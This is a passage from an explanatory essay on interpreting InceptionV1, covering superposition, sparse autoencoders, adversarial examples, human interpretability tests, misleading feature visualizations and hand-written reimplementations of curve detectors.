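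It is less clear how far this applies to InceptionV1, because Elhage and colleagues used synthetic features and were unsure what would generalise to real networks. The main condition does seem to hold, since most positions in a photograph contain no curve and no dog's head. The toy networks also preferred to give opposite directions to features that never occur together, which loosely resembles how InceptionV1 mixes cars and dogs. If real layers also represent more features than they have neurons, they have plenty of room. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, and they found preliminary evidence that the noise contributes to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to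 change the network's label.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. In that case the analyst has to find as many directions as there are neurons, whereas under superposition there are more directions than neurons, and nobody knows in advance how many.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

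A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of the network under study. Write x for the activations of all the layer's neurons at one position in an image, which is 480 numbers in mixed3b. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, with the commonest choice of penalty, the autoencoder is:

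```
encoder:    f  = ReLU( W_enc · x + b_enc )
decoder:    x' = W_dec · f + b_dec
loss:       |x − x'|² + λ · Σ_i f_i
```

The encoder turns x into a longer list f, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction (a column of W_dec) and adds the results to reconstruct x. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the sum of the numbers in f, so training favours reconstructions that use few features, none of which are specified in advance.

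The three directions from the toy example show why the penalty is necessary. The stored pair (1, 0) equals one unit of the first feature, but it also equals two units of the first plus one each of the second and third. Both sums reconstruct the pair exactly. The penalty is λ for the first sum and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first sum, which also matches the true cause.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every feature. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. The autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making f tiny and the decoder's directions very long, so researchers fix the directions' length or include it in the penalty. Another design, the k-sparse autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in f.

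The analyst chooses how many entries the dictionary has. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model, with dictionaries from 768 entries (one per dimension of the layer) to 98,304. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of features active at once rose only from 35 to 44. The first doubling of the dictionary cut the error by 18% and the last doubling still cut it by 6%, so there is no obvious size at which the error indicates that the dictionary is complete.

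### New curve detectors and divided neurons

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the five layers of early vision. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as there were neurons. Training used about 5 billion activation vectors, sampled from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions show background and produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled positions with strong activations more often. To save computation, the autoencoder for mixed3a covered only the 3×3 branch, and the one for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch.

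Gorton then ran the synthetic-curve test on the dictionary features. Some closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered, filling several gaps in the family. This is the study's best evidence, because the earlier work had identified the gaps before anyone trained an autoencoder on the layer.

The autoencoder also split some neurons that had been hard to explain into separate features. Olah's team had been unable to classify neuron 44 of conv2d1. The autoencoder divided it among features for brightness gradients at different orientations, colour contrasts and more complex edge patterns. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries and more strongly to those with fur on one side, was split into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur.

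Neuron 359 of mixed3b, one of the double-curve neurons, separated less cleanly. The autoencoder divided it into three main features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature grew weaker and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that how cleanly a neuron separates depends on the sparsity penalty, which the analyst chooses.

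Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and gives examples but doesn't count how many polysemantic neurons the method resolves. A later appendix corrects one of the paper's assumptions. Autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches, and even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The original features remain valid, but autoencoders trained on only one branch must have missed others.

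Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the middle and later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that covered whole layers. The autoencoders had 16 dictionary entries per neuron, with at most 32 entries active at once. In mixed4b, features concentrated in the 5×5 branch responded to animals in particular poses or in particular parts of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, features concentrated in that branch responded to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d lay largely in the 1×1 branch.

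Bozoukov also traced a small circuit. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b affect a feature for animals' faces in mixed4c, which affects features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. To find each link, Bozoukov ablated the activation vector associated with a feature, looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most, and picked the dictionary feature most similar to it. The ablation gives causal evidence that the two vectors are connected, but the last step relies on similarity and may pick the wrong feature. Bozoukov doesn't claim to have catalogued all the features, and the examples don't include neuron 55 of mixed4e. Bozoukov cites a blog post by Gorton, who found interpretable features in polysemantic neurons in the last layer, mixed5b, and a circuit from mixed5a.

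These studies show that sparse autoencoders find meaningful directions at many depths of InceptionV1. They don't show how much of any layer those directions explain, which matters more for a near-complete explanation. A dictionary could contain hundreds of clear features and still leave out much of what the later layers use.

### The activation left over

No sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer exactly, and the part it misses can contain whole features. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions, even with the largest dictionary. On a scale where 0 is the model's performance with the layer's activations set to zero and 1 is its performance with them unchanged, the smallest dictionary scored 0.915 and the largest 0.980. Zeroing a layer is very damaging, so even a small gap on this scale can be a serious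 loss. Neither Gorton's paper nor Bozoukov's reports an equivalent figure for InceptionV1.

Researchers who favour the method can point out that error falls steadily as dictionaries grow, and that newer designs avoid the underestimation caused by the penalty. An analyst can also keep the remainder as an extra term in the sum. The reconstruction is then exact, and the size of the extra term shows how much of the activation remains unexplained. But every layer has its own remainder, and any features hidden there are missing from the circuits.

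Even good reconstruction and high scores on standard evaluations would not prove that an autoencoder had found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders with directions that barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Gorton's curve features are better supported because they passed a test specific to curves, but running the same test on nearly random directions would make the case much stronger.

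### Larger dictionaries, different features

As a dictionary grows, one broad feature often becomes several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In one language model, a feature for base64 text split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the sparsity penalty discourages a dictionary from using a broad feature and its narrow versions together, because activating both increases the penalty. For the same reason, the narrow features tend not to overlap.

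The penalty can also favour features that the network doesn't have. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first description and √2 ≈ 1.41 for the second. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the one with the lower penalty hides the fact that the network represents colour and shape independently.

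Splitting also makes the discovery of the missing curve detectors harder to interpret. Orientation is continuous, and Gorton later reported evidence that the curve features form a continuous family. If so, a larger dictionary could keep adding curve detectors between the existing ones without revealing anything new about the network. The neurons did leave gaps in coverage, but the number of curve detectors found would depend partly on the dictionary's size.

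Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a modified autoencoder on mixed3b to predict, from the activations for one image, the activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of it. Each dictionary feature then includes a record of how it changes under rotation. A curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature does so after half a turn. Gorton used these records to group the features into families, which largely matched those found by Olah's team and were more distinct than those from a standard autoencoder. An analyst can then describe a family once without having to decide whether it has ten members or forty. The method only helps with features related by rotation or reflection, so it is less useful for animals' faces than for curves.

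Leask and colleagues argue more broadly that sparse autoencoders don't find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not divide further. To test completeness, they inserted features from the 1,536-entry dictionary into the 768-entry one, one at a time. The larger dictionary had 657 features (43% of its entries) unlike any in the smaller one. Adding these usually reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Adding features that resembled an existing one usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice.

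To test whether features divide further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the results show that many features are partly compound but not that they reduce completely to simpler ones. The work covers two language models and no vision model.

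Leask and colleagues still recommend using sparse autoencoders, but suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for someone who wants to find the features behind one mistake, but less helpful for explaining the whole network, where no particular size is the natural choice. The lack of a unique dictionary may not rule out a full explanation, because two correct accounts of the same program can divide it into different parts and both predict what it will do. An explanation of InceptionV1 could likewise use any dictionary that works, but it could not leave out features that affect the labels, so the finding that dictionaries are incomplete is more damaging than the finding that they are not unique.

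Some theorists still hope for a unique answer. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it doesn't depend on dictionary size. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) uses learning theory to study whether an algorithm that can query a function close to a sum of features could recover those features, even when they outnumber the dimensions. A guarantee of recovery would apply to InceptionV1 only if its layers were close enough to such sums, which researchers would have to show separately.

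### Storing features and computing with them

A dictionary lists what a layer represents, but a circuit also has to explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. If an autoencoder separates two connected polysemantic neurons into five features each, the analyst can calculate a weight for each of the 25 pairs of features by combining the weights between the neurons that carry them. But these weights ignore the ReLU, as expanded weights do. Suppose two features each add 1 to a neuron whose bias is −1.5. Either feature alone leaves the neuron at zero, but together they give 0.5. The neuron is active only when both features are present, which is not obvious from the separate weights.

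Computing with features also takes far more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of inputs, computing m features requires a number of neurons that grows at least as fast as √(m log m). Storing them can take as few as log m. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, 10,000 features would need about 13 neurons to store and 365 to compute. A layer might therefore store many features that it could not have computed by itself, so showing that it stores them does not explain where they came from.

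*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can compute reliably even when its features are in superposition. The paper constructs a layer that computes AND for every pair of m features, which is 4,950 pairs when m is 100. The number of neurons needed grows only slightly faster than m to the power 2/3, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Adding layers that correct errors can keep noise from building up through a deep network. These results support the idea that a trained network could simulate a larger one with cleaner features.

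But trained networks don't necessarily use these constructions. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a small network on a version of the same task, with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at a time. Every neuron in the trained network was connected to every input and contributed to every output, whereas the theoretical constructions connect each neuron to only a few inputs. An analyst who looked at the neurons one by one would find nothing resembling an AND.

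Newgas nevertheless worked out how the network does it. Each neuron's weights take one of two values, say 0.1 and −0.25, in no discernible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the two weights they have. With a bias of 0.05, and leaving out the noise from other inputs, the groups respond as follows:

| Inputs present | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
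|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is exactly AND. Other inputs add noise, but the network averages it over the many neurons in each group. The same neurons are used for all the other pairs, grouped differently each time. This is encouraging for circuit analysis because a network that looked hopelessly entangled had a short explanation. However, the explanation describes the whole population and doesn't give each neuron a separate function, so it would not satisfy Olah's first definition of full understanding, at least if one counts by neurons.

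*The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that averages can mislead researchers testing such accounts, because a layer's average error across its logical operations can be below one part in 10²¹ while the layer still fails on most inputs. Counting neurons and features doesn't reveal how a layer computes either, because several mechanisms are consistent with having fewer neurons than features.

Another response is to train the sparse features on the computation. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, uses a few active features to predict the output of one part of a network from that part's input, and researchers can build replacement models from transcoders. This addresses the right problem, but the transcoder may not reach the answer in the same way as the original. Newgas chose the task and could check the explanation against it. Nobody has a list of the operations that InceptionV1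 learned, so its analysts have to infer both the features and the operations from the trained network.

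## What if the network relies on features that people cannot recognise?

A sparse autoencoder could perfectly isolate a feature that analysts cannot name because it matches no concept people have. The feature might still fire on some photographs and not others, and help the network choose the right label. If much of InceptionV1's accuracy came from such features, analysts could explain every curve detector and dog-head detector without knowing why the classifier works.

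This worry comes mainly from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A program makes them much as it makes feature visualizations, but it starts from a photograph, raises the score of a chosen wrong class, and keeps the total change too small for people to notice. Many researchers regarded the errors as flukes of high-dimensional data or of overfitting. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the alterations change something in the image that predicts the label.

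### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f(x) is any number computed from the image x, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one:

```
useful:           average of  y · f(x)  is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0
robustly useful:  average of the lowest  y · f(x + δ)  is at least γ,
                  over all permitted alterations δ, for some γ > 0
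```

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can reverse its relation to the label. Suppose a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Photographs of cats contain a faint pattern that raises half of these numbers by 0.005 and lowers the other half by 0.005, and photographs of deer contain the opposite pattern. A feature that adds the numbers raised in cats and subtracts the others (before any scaling) gets 3,072 × 0.005 ≈ 15.4 from the pattern in a cat and −15.4 from the one in a deer. An attacker can move every number by 0.009 against the cat's pattern, a shift of less than 1% of the brightness range that nobody would notice. This lowers the sum by about 27.6, so the cat now scores −12.3.

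The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine, such as "dog" and "bird". The researchers first trained a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) normally. They then altered each training image until this network assigned it to a wrong class, and relabelled the image with that class. On CIFAR-10, they allowed changes about as large as those in the attack on the cat above. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

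| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The other column is harder to interpret because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are dogs. Unless the test images were balanced, the results depend largely on how well the network recognises dogs.

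The last row is the most surprising. In that version, every cat in the training set might be labelled "deer", so a network that learned the visible features of cats would call every cat in the test set a deer, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the alterations, which people can't see. The researchers conclude that the alterations contain features of the target class that also occur in normal photographs of it.

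Of five other architectures trained on the same kind of data, those that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This suggests that the features are in the photographs rather than peculiar to one network.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that while networks rely on non-robust features, no one can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They add that methods which push explanations to look natural hide some of what the network uses. Feature visualization is often such a method, since researchers add constraints to keep its pictures from turning into noise.

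The same study suggests that a classifier does not need most of these features. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, makes it rely on them less. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 90.8% of normal images correctly, 4.4 points below the ordinary network. Under attack, it still classified 70.9% correctly, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. Someone who rebuilt an ordinary classifier from its recognisable features alone might therefore lose little accuracy but end up with a different classifier.

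### Faint clues, copied errors and whiskers

Several researchers soon questioned what the second network had learned. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the alterations might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and estimated that such features could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. This leakage matters when the wrong class is chosen at random, but it poorly explains the last row, where much stronger visible features point to the wrong answer.

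In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it also did well on the normal test set. He regards the original result as a special case of learning from another network's errors. Errors can be informative, presumably because a classifier confuses cats with dogs more often than with ships. But when every cat gets the same wrong label, the labels alone contain no such hints, so the information must still be in the alterations. Still, Wallace's result shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't by itself establish that invisible features exist.

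Some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit quirks of one classifier. According to Ilyas and colleagues, these do not fool other networks, and a network can't learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates such "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights, from examples that use non-robust features. The share of each in a network like InceptionV1 would matter to an analyst, because only non-robust features contribute to accuracy on normal photographs.

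A feature can also be too faint to see in a photograph and yet easy to understand. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A small change to a few pixels could stop the network from detecting a whisker, while a person would still see a cat. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues credit their critics with visualizing some useful non-robust features. If whiskers are typical, the analyst only needs to add small, familiar details to the list of concepts.

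High-low frequency detectors are an encouraging precedent. They puzzled Olah's team at first, although photographers had long known the cue they pick up, a sharp object against a blurred background. Other features that look meaningless may also make sense to someone who knows the right fact about images. But these detectors are only one family in early vision, and successes of this kind are more likely to be published than failures. Analysts can't tell from this precedent whether a neuron that still baffles them is another such case or a real counterexample.

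### Superposition as another explanation

Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that adversarial examples could arise even if every feature were meaningful. When features have overlapping directions, activating one slightly activates others. Suppose a dog feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features and has a bias of −0.3. On a normal photograph without a dog, perhaps five of the 100 are active at strength 1. Together they add 0.25 to the dog feature, which the bias cancels. An attacker who raises all 100 by only 0.1 adds another 0.5, which brings the dog feature to 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.45. The network now detects a dog, although the attacker added nothing that resembles one. The attacker can exploit such overlaps at every layer. This would explain why the alterations look like noise.

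Elhage and colleagues noticed the connection in their toy networks but hesitated to say how much it mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended those experiments by training 30 networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers, varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were easier to attack, apart from a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features that the networks stored. Other researchers also link attacks to overlap between features in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using toy models and public datasets.

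The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. At a given sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better, which suggests that they have less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more dictionary features than normal ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

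We would also expect both findings if Ilyas and colleagues were right. Adversarial training would remove non-robust features, leaving fewer for the autoencoder to reconstruct. An attack that inserted many faint features of another class would increase the number of active features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't manipulate superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes.

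Each mechanism alone can make a simple model vulnerable. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis are vulnerable even though their data contain no faint patterns that predict a label. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. It has no hidden layer, so it cannot superpose features, but it is still vulnerable in directions where a small change to the input strongly affects the classification. Both mechanisms probably contribute to the vulnerability of real networks.

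The clearest way to distinguish between the two accounts would be to reduce superposition in a real network without changing its training data or training it on attacks, but nobody has a reliable way to do this yet. Reducing superposition should make the network much harder to fool if superposition is the main cause of its vulnerability, but should leave it vulnerable if the main cause is non-robust features in the photographs.

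Researchers could already run an easier test by finding which dictionary features an attack activates, then ablating those features while the network classifies normal photographs of the target class. If accuracy falls and no one can name the features, that would support Ilyas and colleagues. If the features have familiar meanings unrelated to the target class, and removing them barely lowers accuracy, that would support Gorton and Lewis. The result would depend on how complete the dictionary was, since the most relevant features might lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

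The relabelling experiment is also disputed. Gorton and Lewis think the new network can learn from altered images because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. This explanation seems to require two separately trained networks, sometimes with different architectures, to overlap their features in similar ways. Researchers could measure whether they do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard for the opposing view. It argues that if non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

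If non-robust features are to blame, the dictionary of InceptionV1's features will contain entries that no one can name. If superposition is to blame, the names may be adequate, but the explanation has to include thousands of small overlaps between features.

### Asking people what a unit responds to

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) directly tested whether people can tell what a network's units detect. They tested 767 units from nine networks, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). They picked each unit at random from a randomly chosen layer, rather than picking units that looked promising, as was done with the curve detectors.

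Participants recruited online saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit. The example images were photographs in one version of the test and feature visualizations in the other.

With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who fully understood 60% of the units and guessed on the rest would score 80%. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every network.

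The test was also very easy, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Those images still activate the unit more than almost all others, but accuracy dropped sharply, and fell nearly to chance when participants were shown feature visualizations. Participants had learned what the strongest images had in common but couldn't predict much about the unit's ordinary behaviour. This harder test did not include GoogLeNet, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to do much better.

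Even the easy version may overstate how much people understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which contain little information about what it detects. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Apparently, they could rule out an answer by seeing what the unit did not detect.

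ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, the ranking reverses, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. Both models achieved about 57% of their possible improvement, so a safer conclusion is that the test can't rank them.

The same study introduced two tasks in which people can't succeed by elimination. Participants saw a picture optimised to activate a feature, nine photographs that activated it and maps of where it fired. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph, or described the feature in a few words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers, and the researchers picked ones that were important to the network's predictions.

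On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, people's clicks scored 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models, which are trained on broader data. People can therefore tell roughly where many important features fire, even in modern networks. They were worse at judging their own understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the foundation models, but it scored lowest for clicks and for agreement between people's descriptions.

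The study did not include InceptionV1, so these results do not extend directly to it. They also provide little evidence about features spread thinly over an image, because the researchers excluded any feature that fired on more than 10% of patches.

Human tests are too slow for a whole dictionary of features, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts an automated test from research on language models. A captioning program describes each patch of an image. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's activation on each patch, and proposes what the feature detects. A language model then uses that proposal to predict the feature's activations on ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

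Chiaburu and colleagues found that this score did not correlate with the usual measures of dictionary quality, which also did not correlate with one another. A dictionary can be sparse, accurate and made of nearly perpendicular directions without its features meaning anything to people. A low score might mean that a feature is unintelligible, or only that the captioning program lacks the vocabulary to describe it.

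### How feature visualization can mislead

Much of what people believe about InceptionV1's neurons comes from feature visualization. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can behave normally while its visualizations show something completely unrelated. They added a small circuit to the last layer of InceptionV1. Call the activation of its feather unit F and that of its donut unit D. An added classifier outputs E = 1 for a natural photograph and E = 0 for an artificial visualization. With k as a very large number, the circuit is equivalent to:

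```
B = ReLU( D − k·E )
C = ReLU( F − k·(1 − E) )
A = B + C
```

On a photograph of a feather, with F = 7 and D = 0, B is 0 and C is 7, so the new unit A outputs 7, the same as the original feather unit. During visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The program that generates an image to excite A therefore draws a donut. The researchers used the same idea to shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer and to make one unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the visualizations of the entire layer reduced InceptionV1's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

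Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like this, and an analyst who read the weights into A would soon find the extra classifier. Geirhos and colleagues' test of the unmodified InceptionV1 is therefore more relevant. They compared the activations caused by a class's visualization with those caused by photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of different classes. They became more alike only in the last third. So InceptionV1 processes a picture optimised to excite its "cat" output differently from a photograph of a cat in most of its layers.

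The researchers conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This seems right for visualizations of the final classes, but their check is less informative about early vision. An image optimised for a curve detector passes through only five layers, and their check didn't test such images.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit: the images that excite a unit most and least do not determine its response to any other image. For example, two units could both have their highest activation, 10, for the same drawing of a curve, while a whisker activates one at 9 and the other at 0. The proof covers neural networks in general, so no refinement of the method can guarantee how a unit responds to other images without further knowledge of the unit. Circuit analysts have such knowledge because they can read the weights. Geirhos and colleagues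 recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence.

This doesn't much affect the curve detectors, which passed seven different tests. It matters more for the many neurons in the catalogue of early vision that researchers studied for only a few minutes and may have named on the basis of a striking picture. Those names are best treated as hypotheses, so some of the 30% of neurons that Olah counted as understood could be misnamed.

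### Explaining a feature without a name

In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, Christiano says he doesn't generally expect individual neurons to have simple explanations. Many "might be complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts", where a person can grasp only one small aspect at a time. Often a neuron will make sense only together with many others. He compares such a neuron to a transistor in a computer, which takes part in so many calculations that asking what it means is pointless. He adds that he would have expected existing networks to be messier than they seem, so the successes with clean neurons count against his view.

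Christiano thinks that even if the neurons are messy, researchers could still aim to write an algorithm that they fully understand and that achieves the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as the network. Success depends on whether people can build very complex structures out of parts they understand, in ways they understand. He concedes that "understand" would need a good deal of clarification for difficult models.

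A reader's comment on Christiano's post describes a real network that classifies neurons by the chemical signals they use, based on electron microscope images of brain tissue. Human experts don't know how to do this. The researchers suspect that the network relies on subtle differences in the size or shape of vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold those chemicals. If so, its features were unfamiliar to people but could still be explained in familiar terms.

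An analyst can sometimes explain a feature without a name by stating what goes into it and what it is used for. Suppose nobody had worked out why high-low frequency detectors exist. With invented weights, one of them might compute:

```
ReLU( 0.8 · fine pattern on left
    + 0.6 · smooth area on right
    − 0.9 · fine pattern on right
    − 0.7 )
```

The neuron's output is 0.7 when there is a fine pattern on the left and a smooth area on the right, and 0 when the pattern covers both sides or both sides are smooth. Someone who had never thought about blurred backgrounds could still predict when this neuron fires, and could see from its outgoing weights that it excites boundary detectors. The computation is clear without the idea of blur, but that idea gives a reason why the feature is useful and suggests that it will help less in drawings, where everything is equally sharp.

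The faint pattern in the cat photographs is a harder case. An analyst could list the 3,072 signs, note that the sum supports "cat", and predict the feature's value on any image, but this list only copies the weights. It would become an explanation if the signs followed from a rule, for example if the pattern came from how image compression treats fur. The analyst could then work out the signs for images of another size without looking at the network.

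Features deep in the network are harder to describe, because their inputs may be unnamed too. If each feature depends mainly on ten in the previous layer, and the nearest recognisable features are three layers back, a description has to follow 1,000 paths to reach them. Some uses of an explanation also require named features. For example, an auditor checking a classifier for bias can trace an unnamed feature's effects on the labels, but can't tell whether the feature represents a person's sex or the lighting.

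Researchers could test the limits of this approach by giving people a feature's weights and the names of its neighbours, but no images. Participants would then predict which of two photographs activates the feature more, and how ablating it would change the label. They would probably succeed with high-low frequency detectors. In InceptionV1's later layers, where analysts understood only about a quarter of the neurons, judging by Olah's figures, most features would have too few named neighbours for anyone to attempt the test.

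## Can the network be rebuilt from its explanation?

A demanding way to test an explanation is to build a working part from it, put that part into the network in place of the original, and measure how much worse the network performs. Olah's team did this by hand for InceptionV1's curve detectors. More recent studies do something similar for whole vision transformers, but the replacement parts are trained rather than written by hand, so a successful swap doesn't show that anyone understands those parts.

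### Curve detectors written by a short program

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues trace the curve detectors of mixed3b back through the five layers of early vision. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle. These feed into rough line detectors called "proto-lines". The network combines proto-lines into detectors for lines and early curves, and combines those into the full curve detectors.

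One rule covers most of the steps. A detector for a shape takes positive weights from detectors for simpler shapes that lie along its tangent, which is the direction in which the shape runs at each point. In a simplified case, a detector for an arch would take these inputs from the line detectors of an earlier layer:

```
 .   .   —   .   .
 .   /   .   \   .
 |   .   .   .   |
 .   .   .   .   .
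 .   .   .   .   .
```

Each stroke marks a position in the grid where the line detector for that angle gets a positive weight. An arch runs vertically at its left end, so the vertical line detector gets a positive weight there and the horizontal one does not. Turning the pattern by 36 degrees gives the weights for the next of the ten curve detectors. With ten line detectors, ten curve detectors and a 5×5 grid, the rule sets 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights, most of them to zero.

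Rules like this are short enough to program. Olah describes writing a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. He calls this a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without seeing the original code. Cammarata later expanded this hand-written network for the article. The natural circuit has about 50,000 parameters, too many for anyone to remember one by one, so Olah must have worked from general principles.

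Olah had already studied these families of neurons at length, so he knew which intermediate shapes to build and in which layers. The exercise shows that he understood the design well enough to reproduce it, but not that someone could have deduced it by thinking about curves.

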